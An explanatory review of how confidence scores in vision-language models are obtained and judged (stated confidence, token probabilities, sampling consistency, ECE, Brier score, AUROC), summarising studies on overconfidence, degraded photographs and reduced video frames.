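# Confidence, self-criticism and error detection in vision-language models

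## What a confidence score is and how it is judged

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input, such as a photograph, scan, chart or screenshot with a question about it, and writes an answer. Most VLMs have two main parts, a vision encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers and a large language model that writes the text. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the connection between them as a lightweight bridge. The language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one.

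A vision-language model (VLM) can misread an image, or read it correctly and then reason badly. Either way, the wrong answer tends to be as fluent as a right one. Research on confidence, self-criticism and error detection looks for a signal in the model's output that separates wrong answers from right ones. A system with such a signal could abstain, either by declining to answer or by handing the case to a person. The usual candidate is a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that is supposed to be the probability that the answer is right.

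### Three sources of a confidence score

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, and the number it gives is called stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, showed photographs of food to models from the open Qwen2-VL family, offered four possible names for the dish, and tried several prompts, one of which told the model to "rate your confidence from 0 to 100". A short program then found the number in the reply and divided it by 100. This method takes a few extra tokens and works with any model that outputs text, and readers need no training to interpret the result.

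Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works only if the model follows the instruction. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL wrote a readable number in 99% of its replies, but in only 64% once Ferdous had compressed it to 4-bit precision to save memory. SmolVLM, another small model, mostly returned just the name of the dish. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, got a number from it in one try out of five with the best of three prompt wordings. Researchers also have to decide what a missing number counts as (Dang and colleagues use 50 out of 100). Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that even when a model gives a number, it may reflect a style of talking picked up in training and have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

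Token-probability confidence skips the asking and uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing. Ferdous takes the mean over the tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the answer is "spring rolls", written as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the confidence is 0.80. Other researchers multiply the probabilities (0.63) or take the lowest (0.70), so "token probability" can refer to different quantities in different papers. For multiple-choice questions, Dang and colleagues look only at the option letter and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. The average must include only the answer's tokens. If it also includes the line where the model writes "Confidence: 85", it mixes the two kinds of confidence.

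The score needs no extra computation because the model already computes these probabilities, but it does require access to them. With free-form answers, the probabilities describe a particular wording rather than the claim behind it, a weakness that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. If the model could phrase a claim in twenty ways, each phrasing may get a low probability. Multiple choice mostly avoids this problem because there is only one way to write an answer such as "B".

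Consistency confidence comes from sampling. Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The researcher puts the question $M$ times and counts the share of the sampled answers $\hat{y}_i$ that agree with the answer $\tilde{y}$ under test:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}]$$

This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes $M$ times as much computation as one answer. The increase is largest for models that write a long reasoning trace (the working text before the answer), since every sample repeats the whole trace. Free-form answers again need an extra step to recognize equivalent answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as agreement.

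The survey in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists the access and computation each family of methods needs. The first three columns of the table below follow that survey.

| Kind of confidence | Access needed | Cost, in answers | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Text | About 1 | High, rounded numbers; sometimes no number at all |
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | Measures the wording as well as the claim |
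| Consistency | Text | One per sample | A repeated mistake looks like certainty |

Many of the strongest commercial models return only text, so methods that use only this text are often the only feasible ones, as Wang and Zhang note. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the same reason in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* for studying stated confidence in VLMs. However, Dang and colleagues obtained option-letter probabilities for two older closed models from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, through the ordinary programming interface.

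### A number, a follow-up question and a critique

A model usually states its confidence in the same reply as its answer. A researcher can instead wait for the answer, then show the model the question and the proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, offered the model two options, True and False, and used the probability of the token for True as the confidence, which they call P(True). This version of the method requires access to token probabilities.

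*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a text-only version called "self-probing", in which the model receives its own answer in a separate chat and writes down how likely that answer is to be correct. The idea comes from people, who often find it easier to spot an error in someone else's work than in their own. Both versions require a second pass, and for a VLM a separate chat means supplying the image again.

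Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, mostly stayed near 50%. P(True) improved with twenty examples in the prompt and, at least for short answers, when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

P(True) is easy to confuse with P(IK), short for "I know", which comes from the same paper. P(IK) is the model's prediction, before it answers, of whether it will get the question right, so it cannot be used to distinguish a good attempt at the question from a bad one.

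A critique is a written judgment, with reasons, of an answer or a reasoning step. A self-critique is a model's critique of its own work. A critique can include information that a single number cannot, such as "the second step misreads the axis", which a person or another model can act on. But it takes more text to produce, and it can itself be wrong. According to the survey by Lin and colleagues, language models are better at repairing an error when given its location than at finding the error unaided, so a good score for corrections is weak evidence that a model can detect errors.

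### Origins in text-only models and classifiers

The problem is older than chatbots. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that sort images and documents into fixed categories and output a probability for each. It compared a 5-layer network of an old design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

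In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, a text-only model, to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The training label was GPT-3's own success rate on that type of problem. On new types of problem, the written confidences did better than token probabilities in one test set and worse in the other. Kadavath and colleagues published P(True) two months later. Xiong and colleagues later asked five existing models, including GPT-4, to state their confidence without any such training. The models mostly gave numbers between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, roughly as people do when they say how sure they are.

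### Scoring the scores

A confidence score is judged on two properties that are easily confused. The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' example, if a model makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The second is ranking, whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

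$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The best possible value is 0. Using ten bins of equal width is a common convention, but Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that changing the number or type of bins can change which method ranks best.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

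$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model gives confidence $c$, the expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$. Its derivative with respect to $c$, $2(c-p)$, is zero only at $c = p$. Giving a confidence above or below $p$ therefore raises the expected penalty, which makes the score usable as a reward in training.

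The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged.

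A deployed system has to turn the ranking into a decision, usually by answering when the confidence is above a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the ranking is good it also lowers risk. For example, when Ferdous ranked the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL by token probability, the top 80% or so contained almost no errors, which corresponds to a coverage of about 0.8 at a risk near 0.

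### Two models with the same accuracy

Two imaginary models each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. Model B gives its correct answers 0.95 and its wrong answers 0.85.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 60 right answers | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.37 |
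| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Risk at threshold 0.90 | No answers | 0 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is 0. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. A threshold at or below 0.60 accepts every answer, including the 40 wrong ones, and a higher threshold rejects every answer.

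Model B's answers fall into two bins. The 60 right answers have a gap of 0.05 and the 40 wrong ones a gap of 0.85, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. That is bad calibration by any standard. But all 2,400 pairs are in the right order, and a threshold at 0.90 catches every error while keeping every correct answer. (With five bins instead of ten, both groups land in the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.31, although the model has not changed.)

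Model A has the better (lower) Brier score, although the measure is supposed to reward both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones. The score is a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separation, plus a constant that depends only on accuracy, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A has no penalty and no credit. Model B gets the largest possible credit, 0.24, but its penalty is 0.29, nearly all of it from the 40 wrong answers given 0.85 confidence. A Brier score alone therefore does not show whether a model can detect its errors.

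Which model is better depends on who uses the score. Someone who takes Model B's "85%" at face value will be wrong every time. An engineer with a few hundred checked answers would soon learn that 0.85 signals a wrong answer, and could set the threshold accordingly or rescale the scores. Checking answers doesn't help with Model A, because its constant score of 0.60 carries no information about which answers are right. Its calibration is also fragile. If it got 30 of 100 right on a harder set of questions, the same constant score would have an ECE of 0.30.

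Real models come close to Model A. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% right and gave 100% confidence for every answer. The ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent, but the AUROC was 0.5, the same as chance, because the confidence was identical for right and wrong answers.

Ferdous's *Bigger or Cheaper?* compares a VLM's stated confidence with its token probabilities on the same answers. The uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model answered 90.4% of 1,900 questions correctly, on clean and artificially damaged photographs, and nearly always stated a confidence of about 0.9. This stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an average AUROC of 0.56. The token probabilities had a worse ECE, 0.053, but a much better average AUROC, 0.95. Anyone choosing by ECE would therefore have picked stated confidence, which hardly detects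 errors. The evidence is narrow (one model family, 100 food photographs in 19 versions, four-way multiple choice), but it shows that the contrast between Model A and Model B can occur in a real model.

AUROC is unreliable when a model makes very few errors and undefined when it makes none. In the study of two small models, Ferdous reports AUROCs of 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability for one model on clean images. That model had 99% accuracy on about 100 questions. Both figures therefore rest on a single wrong answer, so their fairly narrow confidence intervals are not a good reason to trust either one.

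### What extra samples buy

Consistency confidence takes more computation than stated confidence, so it ought to be better at detecting errors. It was in Xiong and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, where the average AUROC across five sets of questions was 0.56 for stated confidence from one answer and 0.73 for agreement among five samples. Most of that gain came from two of the sets. On GSM8K the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93, while on professional law it rose only from 0.52 to 0.66.

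Newer models that write long reasoning traces behave differently. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 17 text-only tasks. In science subjects, a single stated confidence already had an AUROC of 0.74, and agreement among eight samples reached only 0.76. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, and even eight give a coarse scale. Del and colleagues also suggest that, within a long trace, a model may already try out and discard alternatives that would otherwise show up only across samples.

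A simple average of agreement and stated confidence from two samples reached 0.80 in science, higher than either signal alone with eight samples. The same was true in mathematics and the humanities. Similarly, Wang and Zhang's comparison of 24 text-only methods found no single best method, but methods that combined several signals did well.

When token probabilities are available, sampling several answers may not be worth the extra computation. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) predicted which mathematics problems a small text-only model could solve. The lowest token probability in one answer achieved a macro F1 score of 0.76 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.78 for agreement among five answers. This task differs slightly from error detection, because a problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts succeeded.

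None of these comparisons of sampling involved images. With an image, every sample relies on the same encoding of the picture, so an encoding error can affect them all. If the encoder loses a small digit on a chart, all eight samples can give the same wrong number, resulting in a consistency confidence of 1.

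## Measuring stated confidence across many models

In *Overconfidence is Key*, an early test of stated confidence on images, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) used only 39 private photographs from four Japanese cities. They showed these to GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, which were then OpenAI's and Google's new image-reading models. They chose scenes that are hard to interpret and asked how many lamps, birds or octopuses a picture showed, or where it came from. Each prompt also asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%.

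ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Groot and Valdenegro-Toro added a signed version, the net calibration error (NCE), which drops the absolute value from the ECE formula. A negative NCE means overconfidence. Without the absolute value, the sum over bins reduces to overall accuracy minus average confidence, so the choice of bins has no effect. However, overconfidence in one bin can offset underconfidence in another, so a badly calibrated model can score 0.

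GPT-4V got 51.2% of the questions right with an average confidence of 62.6%, for an NCE of about −11 percentage points. Gemini Pro Vision got 50.0% right with an average confidence of 88.4%, for an NCE of about −38. GPT-4V counted one octopus in a picture of five, with 100% confidence. For a flock of birds, it gave no count and stated 0% confidence, which counts as perfect calibration under this scoring.

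With 39 questions and one run per model, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Gemini Pro Vision's overconfidence is too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4V's could be.

### Fifteen models on larger benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2025 with 15 models, though they didn't test every model on every task. MMMU-Pro has difficult questions from many academic subjects, and VideoMMMU has questions about educational videos, from which each model received 32 frames. Visual SimpleQA has factual questions, while MathVista and MathVision have math problems with figures. The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, then give an answer and a confidence.

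The study sorts the models into three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, are trained to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write a reasoning trace before they answer. Visual reasoning models also use the image itself while reasoning. The study includes only two of these, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The table gives MathVision results for six of the models.

| Model | Group | Accuracy | ECE | Error-detection AUROC |
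|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.822 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.724 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.676 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Text reasoning | 39.6% | 0.427 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.510 |

The groups fall into a clear order by ECE, including on MMMU-Pro, where o3 had 0.047, o1 0.245 and GPT-4.1 0.321. The order is less clear by AUROC, which Xuan and colleagues report in their appendix. Skywork-R1V2 had a worse ECE than o4-mini, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large open model, stated confidence on MathVision was practically useless for finding errors.

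### Higher accuracy or lower confidence?

A model that always states 97% confidence will look better calibrated if it gets more questions right. Since o3 was also the most accurate model on MathVision, its low ECE might only reflect its accuracy.

A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if no bin is underconfident. From the published figures, the sum for GPT-4.1 is 0.43 + 0.535, or about 0.97. Its true average confidence is probably close to this, because the calibration curves for most of the models show overconfidence in nearly every bin. For o3 the sum is 0.56 + 0.111, so its average confidence was at most about 0.67. o3 therefore stated much lower confidence than GPT-4.1, as well as being more accurate.

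The adaptation questions in VideoMMMU, which ask the model to apply a video's content to a new problem, are a cleaner test because the two models were almost equally accurate. o3 got 41.7% right and GPT-4.1 got 40.8%, so accuracy explains almost none of the difference in their ECEs (0.092 for o3 and 0.549 for GPT-4.1) or AUROCs (0.796 for o3 and 0.568 for GPT-4.1).

On MathVista, o3 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B each got about 50% right, and o3 again had the lower ECE (0.242 against 0.466). But this time their AUROCs were nearly equal (0.586 and 0.581). o3's confidence was lower by almost the same amount for right and wrong answers, which improved its calibration but didn't make its errors easier to find.

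The MathVista figures may be unreliable, however. All 14 models scored between 40% and 50% on it, while the same models ranged from 18% to 56% on MathVision. The narrow range on MathVista could come from the grading. If a grader marks right answers as wrong, every model looks more overconfident than it is, and the AUROCs move towards 0.5.

Xuan and colleagues credit o3's calibration to reasoning with images. The evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge, because both visual reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, are closed products of one company, and outsiders can't examine why they differ from the rest. On MathVision, o4-mini's ECE was closer to o1's than to o3's. On the text-only version of Visual SimpleQA, o3 had an AUROC of 0.922, against 0.843 for o1 and 0.761 for GPT-4.1. Since o3 kept its lead without images, something else in its training probably contributes.

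### Moving the question into the image

One version of MMMU-Pro puts the whole question inside the image, as in a screenshot. Most models were less accurate and had a higher ECE in this format. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.5%, while its ECE rose from 0.321 to 0.373. For InternVL3 78B, an open model, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 44.5% and ECE rose from 0.387 to 0.496.

In both cases the ECE rose by about as much as the accuracy fell. If these models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence stayed at about 0.97 and 0.94 even though the task had become harder. The AUROCs also hardly changed (0.689 and 0.691 for GPT-4.1), so the confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well as before.

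### The same content as picture and text

A question inside an image still differs from ordinary text in layout and legibility, so Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, a set of problems that each come in two equivalent forms. A function appears as a plot or a formula, a network as a drawing or a table of connections, and a chess position as a picture of the board or a list of moves.

| | Image | Text |
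|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, accuracy | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4.1, ECE | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1, AUROC | 0.569 | 0.773 |
| o3, accuracy | 79.5% | 89.7% |
| o3, ECE | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o3, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.933 |

GPT-4.1 shows the common pattern, with worse calibration on images than on text. o3 is an exception because its ECE is higher on text, but this comes at least partly from underconfidence. On the mathematics problems in text form, o3 got 99.3% right and had an ECE of 0.075. So few errors left little room for overconfidence, so its average confidence must have been between 0.92 and 0.94. A tendency to state less than full confidence raises o3's ECE on easy text problems and lowers it on harder images.

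Both models' AUROC fell by about 0.2 when the content came as an image, so their confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

The mix of tasks may explain part of that loss. In text form, models nearly always solve the mathematics problems but often fail the chess problems. A model that is less confident about chess gets a good overall AUROC, even if it cannot separate its right chess answers from its wrong ones. o3's overall AUROC on text (0.933) is higher than its AUROC in any of the four subject areas. On mathematics images, where o3 got 89.5% right, its AUROC was only 0.551, so its confidence would have been little help in catching the plots it misread.

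### Asking about the image first

Xuan and colleagues then tried to improve these results with a two-stage prompt. The model first describes the image in detail and states its confidence in that description. It then solves the task and states its confidence in the answer, taking the earlier confidence into account. This is meant to separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning.

With the prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on IsoBench images fell from 0.431 to 0.365, and its accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.424 and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.2%.

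These gains are real but modest, and the larger model's gain in accuracy equals about half of its improvement in ECE. By the same calculation as before, its average confidence fell only from about 0.97 to 0.94, still far above its accuracy. The simpler method of asking for a confidence in a second turn, after the answer, lowered the ECE to 0.402. Xuan and colleagues report no AUROC for the two-stage prompt, so it is unknown whether that prompt helps to detect errors.

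On IsoBench images, the simpler second-turn method raised the AUROC of two OpenAI reasoning models, from 0.669 to 0.740 for o1 and from 0.751 to 0.772 for o3.

### Stated confidence against the alternatives

All these figures are for stated confidence. In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) compared stated confidence with confidence based on token probabilities and on consistency. They tested three open models: Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DeepSeek-VL2 16B and the older LLaVA-1.5 7B. They drew 500 or 550 questions from each of three image benchmarks.

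The study labels every answer as either certain or uncertain. For stated confidence, the model writes one of those two words. For token probabilities and for agreement with ten extra samples, Ding and colleagues assign the label using a threshold chosen on separate data. Their main score, alignment, is the share of answers that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain.

On Dyn-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, LLaVA-1.5 had an alignment of 0.90 with consistency confidence and 0.53 with stated confidence. The 0.90 is not evidence of error detection, because LLaVA-1.5 got only 10% of the questions right and labeling every answer uncertain would also score 0.90. The consistency threshold labeled 99% of the answers uncertain. DeepSeek-VL2's score of 0.80 is not evidence of error detection either, because it equals the score for labeling every answer uncertain.

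Visual7W, a set of basic questions about photographs, is more informative because the models got 42% to 48% right. For LLaVA-1.5, labeling every answer uncertain would score 0.58. Consistency and token probabilities both scored 0.71, while the model's reply of "certain" or "uncertain" in a second turn scored 0.42. For DeepSeek-VL2, consistency scored 0.65, token probabilities 0.63, and the second-turn reply 0.48.

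This comparison isn't quite fair, because stated confidence had no fitted threshold. Ding and colleagues also asked for a probability between 0 and 1 and fitted a threshold to that, and both models then reached 0.61 on Visual7W. Much of the shortfall therefore came from taking the word "certain" at face value, though the other two signals still did better.

Agreement among samples worked less well for Qwen2.5-VL because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. It gave an alignment of only 0.57 on Visual7W, just above the 0.52 for labeling everything uncertain. Replacing some of the model's samples with answers from the other two models raised the alignment to 0.63.

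The wording of the request also had large effects. When the second turn began with "I don't think your answer is right", the three models switched to "uncertain" for 93% to 100% of their answers, including the right ones. With a neutral second turn, Qwen2.5-VL called 67% of its Dyn-VQA answers certain when they were wrong, compared with 14% when it gave the label together with the answer. The opposite happened with o1 and o3. It is hard to say whether this is because the models differ or because Xuan and colleagues, in their second prompt, also invited the model to work through the solution again before giving a number.

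Ding and colleagues also put the Dyn-VQA question inside the image. Qwen2.5-VL was then both wrong and certain on 37% of the questions, up from 14%, and DeepSeek-VL2 on 57%, up from 21%. Accuracy rose slightly, but too little to explain the extra certainty.

### Frontier models in 2026

Newer models can state useful confidences, at least on text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

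None of the 200 questions has an image; even the spatial ones describe their scene in words. A quarter of the questions ask for facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Stating 25% confidence is a good policy for these questions, and a model that has learned to do so will score well even if it can't judge whether it has read a chart correctly.

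The same two models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. According to February 2026 figures in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% right with a calibration error of 50 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46. This error is a root-mean-square version of the ECE that gives more weight to large gaps, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Xuan and colleagues.

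The way the exam's questions were chosen probably explains some of the contrast. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a question could be included only if several leading models had failed to answer it correctly, which favors questions with a tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also make a model look overconfident.

Calibration on the exam has improved since its launch in early 2025, when calibration errors above 80 points were normal. After an update in September 2026, the most accurate entry with a published calibration error answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had an error of 39 points. Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. One entry answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20 points, while another answered 46.4% correctly and had an error of 51.

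About 14% of the exam's questions require a diagram or figure, but Scale Labs does not publish a separate calibration error for them. The overall error can't replace it, because in a simple average over all questions, even a 30-point difference between image and text questions would shift the result by only about 4 points. For Humanity's Sixth Sense, a newer test with only image and video questions, Scale Labs' overview lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6% but does not give a calibration error for either.

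## Confidence when the image is degraded or missing

A confidence threshold that an engineer sets on clean images stays useful only if the score falls when the images get worse. Ferdous tested this in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, with 100 food photographs and two models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. A program damaged each photograph in six ways that imitate bad phone pictures: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and loss of resolution. Each kind of damage had three severities, so with the clean originals there were 19 conditions, with about 100 questions in each. (Fog, glare and blur on road images belong to the section on driving.)

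### Error detection on damaged photographs

Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The model made at least five errors in eight of the conditions, enough for the AUROC to be worth comparing. In seven of those eight, token probability had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.97. The AUROC of stated confidence was lower in all seven, mostly between 0.50 and 0.70. The table shows five of the eight conditions.

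| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

SmolVLM gave almost no stated confidences, so Ferdous could evaluate only its token probabilities, which were a weaker guide to whether its answers were correct. Under severe glare, where the model made 26 errors, the AUROC was 0.67. In several milder conditions, the AUROC was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

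The last row of the table shows the harshest low-light setting, which keeps 15% of the brightness and adds noise. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.22, slightly worse than guessing among four options, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM's token probability fell more, from 0.94 to 0.84, but this was still small next to the 55-percentage-point drop in its accuracy, from 0.97 to 0.42. Neither model's token probabilities reliably ranked right answers above wrong ones here (the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.54, and both confidence intervals include 0.5).

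The low-light results seriously undermine the paper's title. The published accuracies imply that Qwen2-VL-2B made about 143 errors, about 78 of them in severe low light, so token probability was a good error detector for less than half of the model's errors. The word "know" also overstates what token probability measures, which is how strongly the answer options compete after the vision encoder has processed the image. If the encoder represents a nearly black photograph as something like chocolate cake, that answer may have no competition, and its probability stays high. It would be fairer to say in the title that the models' token probabilities reveal many errors on legible images.

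The size of the collapse is uncertain. *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which Ferdous dated one day later, tested the uncompressed Qwen2-VL-2B on the same kinds of damage and reported an accuracy of 0.60 in severe low light, compared with 0.22 in the first paper. The second paper does not mention the difference. It counts a bare dish name as an answer even when the model ignores the requested format, which could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because average accuracy in the other 18 conditions was lower in the second study (0.92 against 0.96).

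### Model size and compression

The follow-up compares three models that each fit on a 16-gigabyte graphics card: the 2-billion-parameter model at full precision, the same model compressed to 4 bits, and the 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits. Compressing the small model reduced its accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but the average AUROC of its token probabilities fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The larger compressed model reached 0.98. The AUROC of its stated confidence was still much lower, at 0.69, and was close to chance in every low-light condition.

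Ferdous also ran a test that resembles real use. For each model, Ferdous set a threshold on token probability so that the model would answer on 90% of the clean images, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones.

| Model and condition | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4-bit, severe low light | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| 2B, 4-bit, severe glare | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 7B, 4-bit, severe low light | 0.39 | 1.00 |
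| 7B, 4-bit, severe glare | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The larger model abstained on most of the dark photographs and got the other 39 right, as a model with a good confidence score should. So token probabilities do not fail in the dark for every model. Ferdous still concludes that no configuration is reliable in severe low light and recommends checking image quality separately before the model sees the picture. That advice is sensible given how little data there is. Getting all 39 answers right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and the abstention threshold came from clean versions of the same 100 photographs.

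### Corrections that depend on clean data

Stated confidence that is too high or too low can be rescaled using answers already checked for correctness. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the log-odds of every confidence by a constant $T$. Ferdous fitted $T = 0.5$ on clean images, which turns a confidence of 0.90 into about 0.99. This lowered the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756, because the model was nearly always wrong there and the scaling made it more confident.

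Dang and colleagues tried a more elaborate correction that combines stated and token-probability confidence. For each multiple-choice answer they computed five quantities:

- the token probability of the chosen option
- the stated confidence in that option
- a measure of how closely these two agree
- the gap between the two most probable options
- how concentrated the probabilities are over all the options

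A logistic regression, fitted on answers with known outcomes, combines the five quantities into one confidence score. Its weights cannot be negative, so an increase in any of them never lowers the score. The last step shifts all the scores in the same direction until their average equals the measured accuracy. This doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

Across seven models and six benchmarks, fusion usually improved calibration, sometimes dramatically, but error detection improved in some cases and got worse in others. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.514 with token probability and 0.419 with stated confidence. Fusion cut it to 0.024, but the AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.704 for stated confidence alone. For GPT-4o on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, the ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.019, while the AUROC hardly changed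 (0.913 for token probability, 0.908 for the fused score).

Dang and colleagues ran these comparisons on ordinary benchmark images. Their last step ties average confidence to accuracy on one set of data, so it would probably fail in the same way as temperature scaling if a camera went dark and accuracy collapsed.

### Removing frames from a video

Removing frames from a video takes away some of the evidence rather than just making it harder to read, as damage to a photograph does. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 five-option questions about short clips. When the model saw only 6 frames of each clip instead of 15 to 18, its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run where the model was asked for only a letter, its confidence as measured by token probability rose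 slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

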